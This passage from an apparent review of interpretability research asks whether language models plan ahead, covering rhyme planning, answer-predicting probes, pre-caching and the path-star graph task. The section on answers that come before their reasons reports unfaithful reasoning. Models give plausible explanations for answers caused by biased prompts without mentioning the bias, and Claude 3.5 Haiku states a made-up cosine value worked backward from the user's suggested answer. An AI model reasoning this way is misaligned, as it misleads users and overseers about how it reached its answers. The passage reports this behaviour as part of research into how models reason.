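To look for a plan, they broke the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. They count a feature as planning for a later token if it passes two tests:

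- **Future-token encoding.** The later token is among the tokens whose scores the feature raises most.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the planned token, and removes the planned token from the output.

Testing every feature would take a lot of computation. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens would need about 42 million tests. Nainani and colleagues therefore kept only the features that mattered most for each prediction, which left between 20,000 and 30,000, and then tested related features together.

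No feature passed both tests at any point in the couplet. The features that contributed to "habit" included some for sounds such as "et" and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". They affected the choice of "habit" only when the model was about to write it, and suppressing them earlier did not change the rest of the line. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

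The result covers a single couplet, and the method can miss a plan because the features that Nainani and colleagues kept had to account for only 60% of each prediction and all came from the feedforward networks. But if Gemma-2-2B had relied on a "habit" feature as Claude relied on its "rabbit" feature, suppressing that feature should have changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

### Planning in code

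Nainani and colleagues found more signs of planning when the same model wrote short Python programs. They took 60 problems that the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B could solve, classified the model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and left the other 36 unclassified. In some of these unclear cases, the supposedly planned token was already in the prompt. In others, suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

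In one problem, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the code needs a "1" to select the second item. Eight tokens before the "1", the model could write either a comma after the list's name, which would leave room for a sorting rule, or a closing bracket. A feature that promotes "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the rule, so the program failed its test. This is a good candidate for planning because the comma is useful only if something follows it.

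Another example is less convincing. To compute a tetrahedral number, the model used the formula

T(n) = n × (n + 1) × (n + 2) / 6

Suppressing a feature for the "2" made the model abandon the formula for a different method that gave wrong answers. But Nainani and colleagues trace this apparent plan to the word "find" near the start of the prompt, before the model had read what it was supposed to find. Attention can't use information from later words, so the feature at "find" can't be a plan for this formula. It may promote "2" for some unrelated reason, and suppressing it may disrupt the program. A feature can therefore pass both tests without being a plan, even though the tests are strict in other ways.

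The researchers also gave the 24 classified problems to the base version of the model, which had no instruction training. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The researchers had selected only problems that the instruction-trained version could solve, so part of this gap could arise because the planning problems were harder. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model reached the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training helps a model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

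### Where models keep the rhyme

The line break is a natural place to look for a plan in other models, because at that point a model has processed the whole first line but has not started the second. Maar and colleagues looked there in the same 23 open models that they tested on articles. They chose ten rhymes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each. For each rhyme, they used 85 lines to build steering vectors and the other 20 to test them, with 50 completions per line.

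Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one, although a few of those weakest at rhyming did worse. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui found much the same pattern by patching instead of steering. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the state at every layer of one position:

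| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The effect at the line break appears abruptly between the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. Size alone can't explain it, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and doesn't show it. The presence of information about the rhyme at the line break can't explain it either, because all the Gemma-3 models have some. In these models, the advantage of probes at the line break over probes at the first word of the new line grows steadily with size, from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model, but only the 27B model seems to use the information.

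Ma and Rui also patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. Patching the rhyme word worked well in early layers, then lost most of its effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the line break began to work, and its success rate peaked at 63% at layer 33. The model seems to move the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break, then use it from there when producing later words. The 63% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates between 40% and 90%. But steering with many more prompts showed the same change around layer 30, and rates at the line break reached 85% to 95%.

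A few attention heads carry out most of this transfer. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but when Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of the five heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word, the rhyme switched in 46% of completions.

To isolate the route more carefully, they changed only the state at the rhyme word, recorded what the five heads then sent to the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the line break. Random sets of heads had no effect.

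*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeats the test of where steering works on open models, using cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used on Claude. Changing the state at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of its comparisons, and features that anticipate the rhyme were no more common at the line break than elsewhere. So there is little evidence that open models other than Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B use the line break as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

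### A plan or a record of what to rhyme with

Steering a model at the rhyme word could change the rhyme of the next line even if the model hasn't planned that line. Similarly, a poet who improvises has to remember what to rhyme with, so if someone changes "fright" to "fear" in the first line, the poet will end the next line on a different rhyme without having planned anything.

Changing the vector at the rhyme word often seems to have almost the same effect as editing the word in the prompt. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers, and four of Ma and Rui's five examples of successful patches at the rhyme word are at layers 0, 1 or 2. That early in the network, the vector at a word contains little beyond the word's identity, so any model that can rhyme at all should respond when it is replaced.

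The line break is more informative than the rhyme word because it has no sound of its own. If changing the model's internal state there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information about the rhyme there and used it later. But that information could still be a copy of the first line's sound. The five attention heads that Ma and Rui identified attend to the rhyme word, as a copying mechanism would. Ma and Rui measured only whether the second line ended on the new rhyme, so their experiment doesn't show whether Gemma-3-27B had chosen a word by the line break or had only stored the sound to match.

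The Claude experiments come closer to answering this question. A record of the sound in "night" can't explain why a model changes from "fight" to "light", and a record of "grab it" can't explain why it prepares for "rabbit" in one case and "habit" in another. Researchers have to look at the words in between to show planning in a model that stores only the sound.

### Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme

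Steering often changes the words leading up to the rhyme. In one example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma2 9B originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The word "golden" leads naturally to "light", unlike the original "where true joy will".

Maar and colleagues measured such preparation with a regeneration test. They took a model's second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word and the whole first line. They then had the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every" with no sign that it came from a poem. If the model had written those words to set up a rhyme with "brick", it should still choose words like "trick" more often than it would after a line written for another rhyme.

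All the models passed this test. Lines the models wrote under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to their own rhymes. This is the main evidence for Maar and colleagues' claim that such planning is "a universal mechanism", present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

The test has two weaknesses. First, a poem's subject can favour certain rhymes. Suppose the first line ends in "night" and the second mentions stars because the poem is about the night. "Light" is then a likely ending whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Steering helps control for the subject by keeping the first line the same. The second weakness is that a steering vector built from lines ending in "light" and "night" may also carry some of their meaning.

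The test also removes only the last word, so a model could pass it by writing most of the line without a plan and then choosing "golden" just before the end because it leads to "light".

In a more demanding test, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3-32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics and gave them to smaller Qwen-3 models to complete. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% including pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

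The researchers then steered the models towards another rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for the new rhyme by 7. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if vowel rhymes counted. The words in the middle of the next line changed too.

To test whether the model had chosen those words to fit the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line. They gave each line back to the model and steered it towards the new rhyme again. If the earlier words had been chosen to fit that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the steered line than after the original. It did about equally well after both. Without further steering, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen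 conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets.

This test is harder to pass than the regeneration test because it keeps the first line and the steering. A slight preference for "light" after "golden" may make little difference when the model is already likely to rhyme with "night". The regeneration test removes both, so it can detect weaker preparation. Both teams tested Qwen3 models, and both results can be right if the lines slightly favour the rhyme but do not depend on it.

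### Looking back near the end of the line

The circuits the two teams found also suggest that most of the preparation happens late. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, Qwen3-14B follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model seems to begin the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. These make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring back features for the "-ayed" sound, which eventually lead to "laid".

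Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but they contribute much only at certain positions, usually towards the end. For example, after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model writes "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering it towards an "-ain" rhyme changes "every trick" to "sun and rain".

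To measure how much the two heads contribute, the researchers compared the scores of "sun" and "every". Normally "every" is ahead by 2.6, and under steering "sun" is ahead by 5.48. When they left the model unsteered but gave the two heads the outputs they have under steering, "sun" was ahead by 4.61. The heads therefore account for

(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 0.89

or 89% of the change. Across the four couplets that the researchers analysed, the share was between 59% and 93%. In the brick couplet, the model chooses "sun" two words before "rain", so it is preparing for the rhyme, but only over a short phrase.

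Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of such short plans in Qwen3-14B. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". The researchers strengthened such features while models continued 100 children's stories. The models often wrote the word, and the larger ones more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect depended on how much the researchers strengthened the features. Strengthening a feature for a particular word made the models write text that led up to that word in a way that strengthening features for a rhyme sound had not. This fits the results of the Claude experiments with "rabbit" and "fight".

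### How widespread planning is

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "planning". A stored rhyme sound is enough for forward planning as Maar and colleagues define it. Hanna and Ameisen accept a stored sound as forward planning if it causes the rhyme, but call it latent planning only if it also shapes the earlier words. Nainani and colleagues look for features that promote one particular later token, so a model that stored only the sound "-ight" would fail their test. Ma and Rui require the state at a given position to change the rhyme, but they don't test whether the words in between prepare for it. Summaries of the same paper also differ. *Planning or Improvisation?* describes Hanna and Ameisen as reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen3, while they report that these models plan little when completing couplets.

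The results conflict much less once we separate these definitions. Every model that Maar and colleagues tested can carry a rhyme sound into the next line, and its lines at least slightly favour that rhyme. This weak kind of planning may be universal among such models. Preparing a short phrase for a particular word seems to be more common in larger models. The evidence that a model can choose a word at the line break and build the whole line around it comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems.

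Researchers have mostly used the most detailed methods on smaller models, which are the least likely to plan, because few open transcoders exist for larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders covered Qwen-3 models only up to 14 billion parameters, and Nainani and colleagues studied a model with 2 billion. Ma and Rui could study Llama-3.1-70B because patching takes less compute, but patching a rhyme sound can't reveal a plan for a particular word.

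Gemma-3-27B would be good for a more direct comparison with Claude, since it is open and already keeps the rhyme at the line break. Researchers could replace one planned word with another that rhymes with it, such as "fight" with "light", and measure how early in the line the wording changes. If it changed from the first few words, that would be strong evidence of planning across a whole line in a model that anyone can inspect. If only the last phrase changed, the model would look more like Qwen3-14B, even though Qwen3-14B keeps the rhyme in a different place.

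## What a model's state before answering reveals about the whole answer

Unlike a line that has to rhyme, most writing doesn't have to end on a particular sound or word. The question of why oceans matter, for example, has many acceptable answers. To find out how far ahead a model's state contains information about this kind of text, researchers have tried to predict properties of an answer from that state before the model writes its first word.

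Earlier work had looked for particular words or topics. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues found that the state at a single token holds some information about several later tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover the topic of a paragraph from the model's state just before it started writing that paragraph.

### Six properties of an answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, extended this approach to whole answers. They trained probes to predict six things:

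- the length of an answer to a general question
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that appears when the model continues a children's story
- the option the model picks in a multiple-choice question, after first explaining its choice
- whether the option it picks is correct
- whether it takes the right view of a true or false statement

The study excluded stories that named the animal in the first two words and answers that opened with the chosen option, because the next-token prediction alone could reveal the animal or the choice. The main tests used four instruction-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with their base versions. The models always wrote the most likely token, so each prompt had only one answer to predict.

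For length and number of steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-trained models and more weakly in the base models. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the two yes-or-no properties. The probes also worked, though less well, on a different set of questions from the one they were trained on. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test on Llama-3-8B and got scores between 0.6 and 0.7.

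Dong and colleagues tested how well probes could predict an answer's length and the animal in a story, using models from four families with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models, but they did not always do better on a large model from one family than on a smaller one from another.

The models could not report this information well. When the researchers asked them to estimate the length of their answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths. Most instruction-trained models did only slightly better, and still far worse than the probes.

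In a summary for non-specialists, Dong and colleagues describe the models as creating "secret blueprints" before they start writing. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in two of the tasks predicting the "whole answer" means looking about a sentence ahead. The story continuations were one sentence long, and the prompt for the multiple-choice questions asked for an explanation in one short sentence.

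The probe data also included states from partway through the answers, some only a few tokens before the word that the probe had to predict. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that, in models that reason in writing, a probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. A model's state has to contain a word when the model is about to write it, so a high score there is little evidence of planning. But Hanna and Ameisen used only the state at the end of the prompt and found similar scores for Llama-3-8B, so the animal result does not depend on the later states.

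### Whether the probe reads a plan or the question

A person could make some of the same predictions from the prompt alone. A question about why oceans matter calls for several paragraphs. A story that opens in a park is more likely to involve a squirrel than one that opens at sea, and a hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. To respond sensibly, a model has to represent the prompt's topic and difficulty to some extent. A probe could use that information even if the model had planned nothing. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing but not with a predictor that sees only the prompt's text.

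Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found this problem with predictions of length. They studied written reasoning on 12 kinds of task, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. Early in the reasoning, their probes could predict its total length well on only two tasks. One was deciding whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. The model goes through the list digit by digit, so a longer list means longer reasoning, and a probe only needs to detect the length of the list.

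Another task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. The length of the reasoning there depends on the path, which the model has not yet traced, and the probe predicted that length poorly. If the model had already worked out the path, the probe should have done well on this task too.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, made the missing comparison with text-only predictors. They had four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, write 500 long stories each. Another model picked out the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each one as changing a character's thoughts or feelings, a relationship, or the outside world. At the end of each event, the researchers used probes to try to predict the labels of later events.

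In all four models, the probes beat a guess based on how common each label is for at least the next four events. For the next event in OLMo, an open model, the probes had an average precision of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the guess. The researchers also trained two predictors on numerical summaries of the story so far, without access to the model's state. The probes beat both predictors by 0.04 to 0.09 on the next event, but had no reliable advantage on later events. Most of what the probes can predict about later events may therefore be available from the story so far.

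Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo along their probe's direction for relationship events. Steering one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. Gemma's states had given the best predictions, but steering it in either direction made relationship events rarer and often ruined the text. Even the OLMo result doesn't show that the state at the end of one event determines what happens next, because the steering continued through the whole story.

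Hanna and Ameisen make the most direct objection to Dong and colleagues, arguing that a successful probe is not evidence of planning. When they replaced the model's state at the end of a story prompt, the animal in the story changed in less than 30% of cases, and rarely to the intended one.

They also point out that the words leading up to the animal are not specific to it. One continuation reads "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but many other animals could be small and curious. The model could have written everything up to "curious" before choosing a fox. If so, the probe succeeds because the story's opening makes a fox likely, and the model later makes the same choice by processing that opening again.

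Replacing one state is not a conclusive test, because the model may also have stored its choice at earlier tokens. Llama-3-8B, the only model in this test that Dong and colleagues also studied, produced the intended animal more often than the other models did. But it still did so less than 10% of the time, so the state that the probe reads has little effect on which animal the model produces.

### Predictable answers in unpredictable words

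The probes that Ma and Rui trained were good at predicting tokens about eight positions ahead in couplets, but in ordinary text they did no better at that distance than guesses based on word frequencies. Three models produced the ordinary text by continuing passages from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The probes had five guesses at each token, and the result was the same at every layer of all three models.

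This is compatible with Dong and colleagues' results because the two sets of probes had different tasks. Suppose that, judging from a model's state, 1,000 sentences are equally likely to come next, and 700 of them introduce a dog. A probe that predicts a dog will be right 70% of the time, while one that predicts the exact sentence will be right only 0.1% of the time.

Ma and Rui's probes also had to get the token's position right. If the model writes "a small, very curious fox" instead of "a small, curious fox", every token after "very" shifts one position later. A probe for the eighth token may then be wrong even though a probe for the animal is still right. The animal probe also has only four options, while the token probe has the whole vocabulary.

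A state can reveal the general character of an answer without revealing its words. Xu and colleagues found the same contrast within written reasoning. In their specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but were less accurate for later ones. The probe stayed accurate over longer distances only on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, such as counting digits.

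Ma and Rui trained simple probes on only 1,000 passages. Better probes might find more, so the result doesn't prove that the information is absent.

### Why a state contains information about later tokens

Next-token training seems to give a model no reason to prepare for anything beyond the next token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations for why models' states are useful later anyway:

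- **Pre-caching.** The model computes something that does not help with the next token, because later tokens will need it.
- **Breadcrumbs.** The model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help with later ones.

A model needs to recognise a request for a recipe to choose the first word of its answer. The same information will help it write the list of ingredients, so it would be a breadcrumb. Working out the cooking time while still writing the title would be pre-caching, because the model doesn't need the cooking time to write the title.

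Training can produce pre-caching because of attention. The training program measures the model's error, or loss, at every position and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. The computation at position i affects the loss there, but it also affects the losses at later positions, which read its results through attention. If θᵢ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the adjustment follows the sum

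Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, where j ≥ i

Ordinary training adjusts a model's computation at each position to improve both the immediate prediction and later ones. Wu and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that comes from later predictions, and called the result "myopic" training. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but its training doesn't directly encourage pre-caching, which is computing information at one position for use at later ones. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model on a task, pre-caching must matter for that task.

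They first tried this on an artificial task that calls for preparation. At each position, a model receives a random number x and a switch z, and has to output

y = x if z = 0, or sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀) if z = 1

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output. But a model with only two layers has trouble computing ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds them up later.

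The ordinary models learned to do this. Probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, and the models' errors were small. The myopic models did little better than a model that always outputs zero:

| How often the sum is needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of positions | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| Every position | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

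Always outputting zero gives a loss of 1.26. In the 1% case, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine, but the model still computes it. Next-token training can therefore teach a transformer to compute a value in advance even when it will probably never use it.

Language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, from scratch. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept

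(5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28) = 0.94

or 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Most of what GPT-2 takes from its earlier states is breadcrumbs.

The same small architecture did rely on pre-caching for multiplication. The researchers padded the numbers with extra zeros, which gave the model more forward passes before it had to answer. This helped the ordinary model, which got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right when they padded each number to ten digits. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% with the extra zeros. Its training did not reward useful computation at a zero, since that computation would not help predict the next zero.

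Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million upward, the gap between them grew with size, so larger models seem to do more pre-caching. However, these models had already had ordinary training before the myopic training began, so part of the gap might come from larger models having more to unlearn. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, too short to show whether a model prepares for something several paragraphs away, and the largest model is small by current standards.

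Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If it learns a computation because the result helps at one position, it may also perform that computation where the result has no immediate use. Someone who finds this information with a probe could mistake it for preparation. In their experiments on simple artificial tasks, models represented such features worst when the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing.

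The probes in Dong and colleagues' experiments could be detecting any of these. Representing what kind of text is coming helps a model start a story sentence or a solution, and that representation alone may be enough to predict length or a likely animal. Breadcrumbs can still affect the answer, because a representation of "recipe" that helps choose the opening word may also determine much of what follows, without any separate computation for later words.

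### Answers that come before their reasons

Models often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. If a model's state already determines the answer before the reasoning starts, that is more specific foresight than a rough idea of length.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on five Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt asked a question with two possible answers and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers averaged the states at the final colon for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They then measured how closely the state for a new question pointed in the resulting direction.

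The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
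| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict where written reasoning barely affected accuracy, and hardest where it helped most. This makes sense if the model already has an answer to the easy questions but works out the logic problems as it writes.

The probe detected more than the correct answer, which depends only on the question. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with a score of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored much lower, because it would have mispredicted the answers the model got wrong.

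Cox and colleagues then steered along the same direction during the models' reasoning. This often reversed the answer, more often than steering in random directions did. In one example, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the wrong answer that followed. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion they didn't support. Because the steering continued at every token of the reasoning, it doesn't show that the state before the reasoning was enough to determine the answer.

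That early answer can also change. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on anachronism questions with an argument for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The state before the reasoning seems to hold a strong leaning toward one answer, which the reasoning text can still change.

Decisions to act can show the same pattern. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether reasoning models would call an external tool, in some cases before the models had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When it did, the models often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

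The final answer is usually harder to detect early when a problem needs several dependent steps. On the odd-or-even task, the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' probe stayed at about 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two Qwen models after each step of their solutions to school maths problems and asked for the final answer. The models had it early in less than 5% of cases, and their accuracy rose as they worked through the steps.

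Xu and colleagues used the difference to shorten Qwen3-32B's reasoning. When a probe on the first five tokens of the reasoning predicted the answer with high confidence, they skipped the rest and had the model answer directly. This cut 16% of the reasoning on common-sense questions and none on the odd-or-even task. Average accuracy across all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

A model can also take its answer from the prompt and then produce reasons for it. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with biased prompts, such as a series of examples in which the right option was always A. The models gave plausible explanations for the answers the bias had caused, but did not mention the pattern.

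In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku can work backward from an answer it has been given. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine itself, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, which leads to 4. Its internal circuit had derived 0.8 from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5.

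The user had supplied the answer, so the model did not have to foresee it. But the answer shaped a step that the model wrote before its conclusion, which is the kind of influence that backward planning requires. In the fox story, by contrast, the wording before "fox" did not depend on which animal was coming.

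## A graph problem that next-token training fails to solve by looking ahead

Some models trained to predict the next token learn to use a word before they write it. The critics' best evidence is a puzzle with a simple solution, on which the same training fails completely. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* as a minimal test of whether such training can teach a model to look ahead.

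### The path-star task

The puzzle uses a graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges). Several arms of equal length lead out from a central node, and one of them ends at a given goal. The model has to write the nodes on that arm in order, starting from the centre. Here is a small example with two arms:

7 → 20 → 5 → 31

7 → 3 → 12 → 44

The model doesn't see this layout. It sees the edges in random order, then the start and the goal:

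5→31, 7→3, 12→44, 7→20, 3→12, 20→5; start 7, goal 31

The right answer is 7, 20, 5, 31. Only the step from 7 to 20 is hard, because 3 and 20 both directly follow 7 and the model can't tell from either number where its arm ends. After that, it only has to find the edge that begins with 20, then the one that begins with 5.

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards. The only edge ending at 31 comes from 5, and the only edge ending at 5 comes from 20, which is next to the centre. A model that traced this route internally could give 20 as the first step.

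Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such puzzles, each with new numbers and a new order of edges. Once the models solved the training puzzles correctly, they were tested on new puzzles of the same size. On arms of five nodes, counting the centre, a small transformer found the right path 49.8% of the time with two arms, 19.1% with five and 8.1% with ten. Random guessing would give 50%, 20% and 10%. Mamba, a recurrent network that is not a transformer, did no better.

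### How the shortcut removes the training signal

Ordinary next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means that the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. In the example, its loss on the nodes after the centre is

−log P(20 | puzzle, 7) − log P(5 | puzzle, 7, 20) − log P(31 | puzzle, 7, 20, 5)

The model can quickly reduce the last two terms by copying. It searches the list of edges for the node it has just seen and writes the node that follows. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

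Once the model has learned to copy, the last two terms are close to zero and have almost no further effect on training, so only the first still matters. A model that guesses between two arms has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on that term.

To do better, the model has to learn to trace the arm back from the goal. Getting one step right doesn't reduce the loss if another step is wrong, because the model then ends up at an arbitrary node. If it could try ten operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and if only one of them worked, the loss wouldn't fall as the model got closer to it. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that finding the path is then at least as hard as learning parity, which means telling whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is hard to learn because changing any one entry changes the answer.

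Bachmann and Nagarajan checked both parts of this explanation. When they made a model start down a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. They also trained GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, to predict only the first step, and it still did no better than guessing. So the first step is hard to learn by itself, and copying makes the model fail because it prevents training on the later nodes from helping it learn that step.

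This may explain why the same kind of training can teach a model to write "an" before "accountant". The model still has to work out the noun from the definition after it sees "an", so it has to learn how, and the result may be available one token earlier. But in the puzzle, the model no longer needs to trace anything back from the goal once it has seen the correct first step.

### Why this is not a case of accumulating errors

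Nearly all the errors in the puzzle come at the first step, whereas LeCun's error formula assumes a small risk of error at every token. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, their small transformer almost always completed the path, even on arms of 40 nodes.

The two problems also need different remedies. A system that detects mistakes and goes back could correct occasional slips by a model that has learned the right method. Such a system could also solve a small puzzle by trying every arm, but the model itself still wouldn't have learned how to choose the right one.

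### Training on more than the next token

Two changes to the training repaired the failure. In the first, Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the model wrote 31, 5, 20, 7 and every step was a simple lookup. In the second, which they call teacherless training, they kept the original order but replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless token. The model then had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large on arms of five nodes:

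| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| First step only | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Teacherless | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Reversed answers | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Reversing the answers avoids the need to look ahead, so the teacherless result is better evidence about planning. During teacherless training, the model became accurate on the later nodes first, which suggests that it learned to work back from the goal. But the method was unreliable. GPT-2 Large scored zero on the graph with two arms of 20 nodes, and the small transformer solved only the easiest graph.

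Teacherless models also answer without reading the nodes they have already written, which is not how language models normally generate text. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed only the training. At each position, their models predicted the next k tokens, with a separate output for each, and the loss was the average

−(1/k) × [log P₁(next token) + log P₂(token after that) + … + log Pₖ(kth token)]

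With k = 2, a model given only 7 has to predict both 20 and 5. It can't copy 5 from the edge that begins with 20, because it hasn't been given 20. But it can find 5 by working back from the goal, since 5 comes directly before it. The loss therefore rewards part of the backward search, and the model can build on that to find 20.

On graphs with two arms of five nodes, this extra prediction raised accuracy to 100%, while ordinary training stayed at 50%. The trained models still wrote their answers one token at a time, using only the first output, so writing this way did not prevent them from looking ahead.

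Huang and colleagues also tested trees that branch at every node, where copying the next node doesn't work. Ordinary training made some progress on these trees, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so the advantage of predicting several tokens doesn't come only from blocking the shortcut. The advantage varies by task. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% on a logic puzzle that requires finding true or false values that satisfy a set of conditions. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

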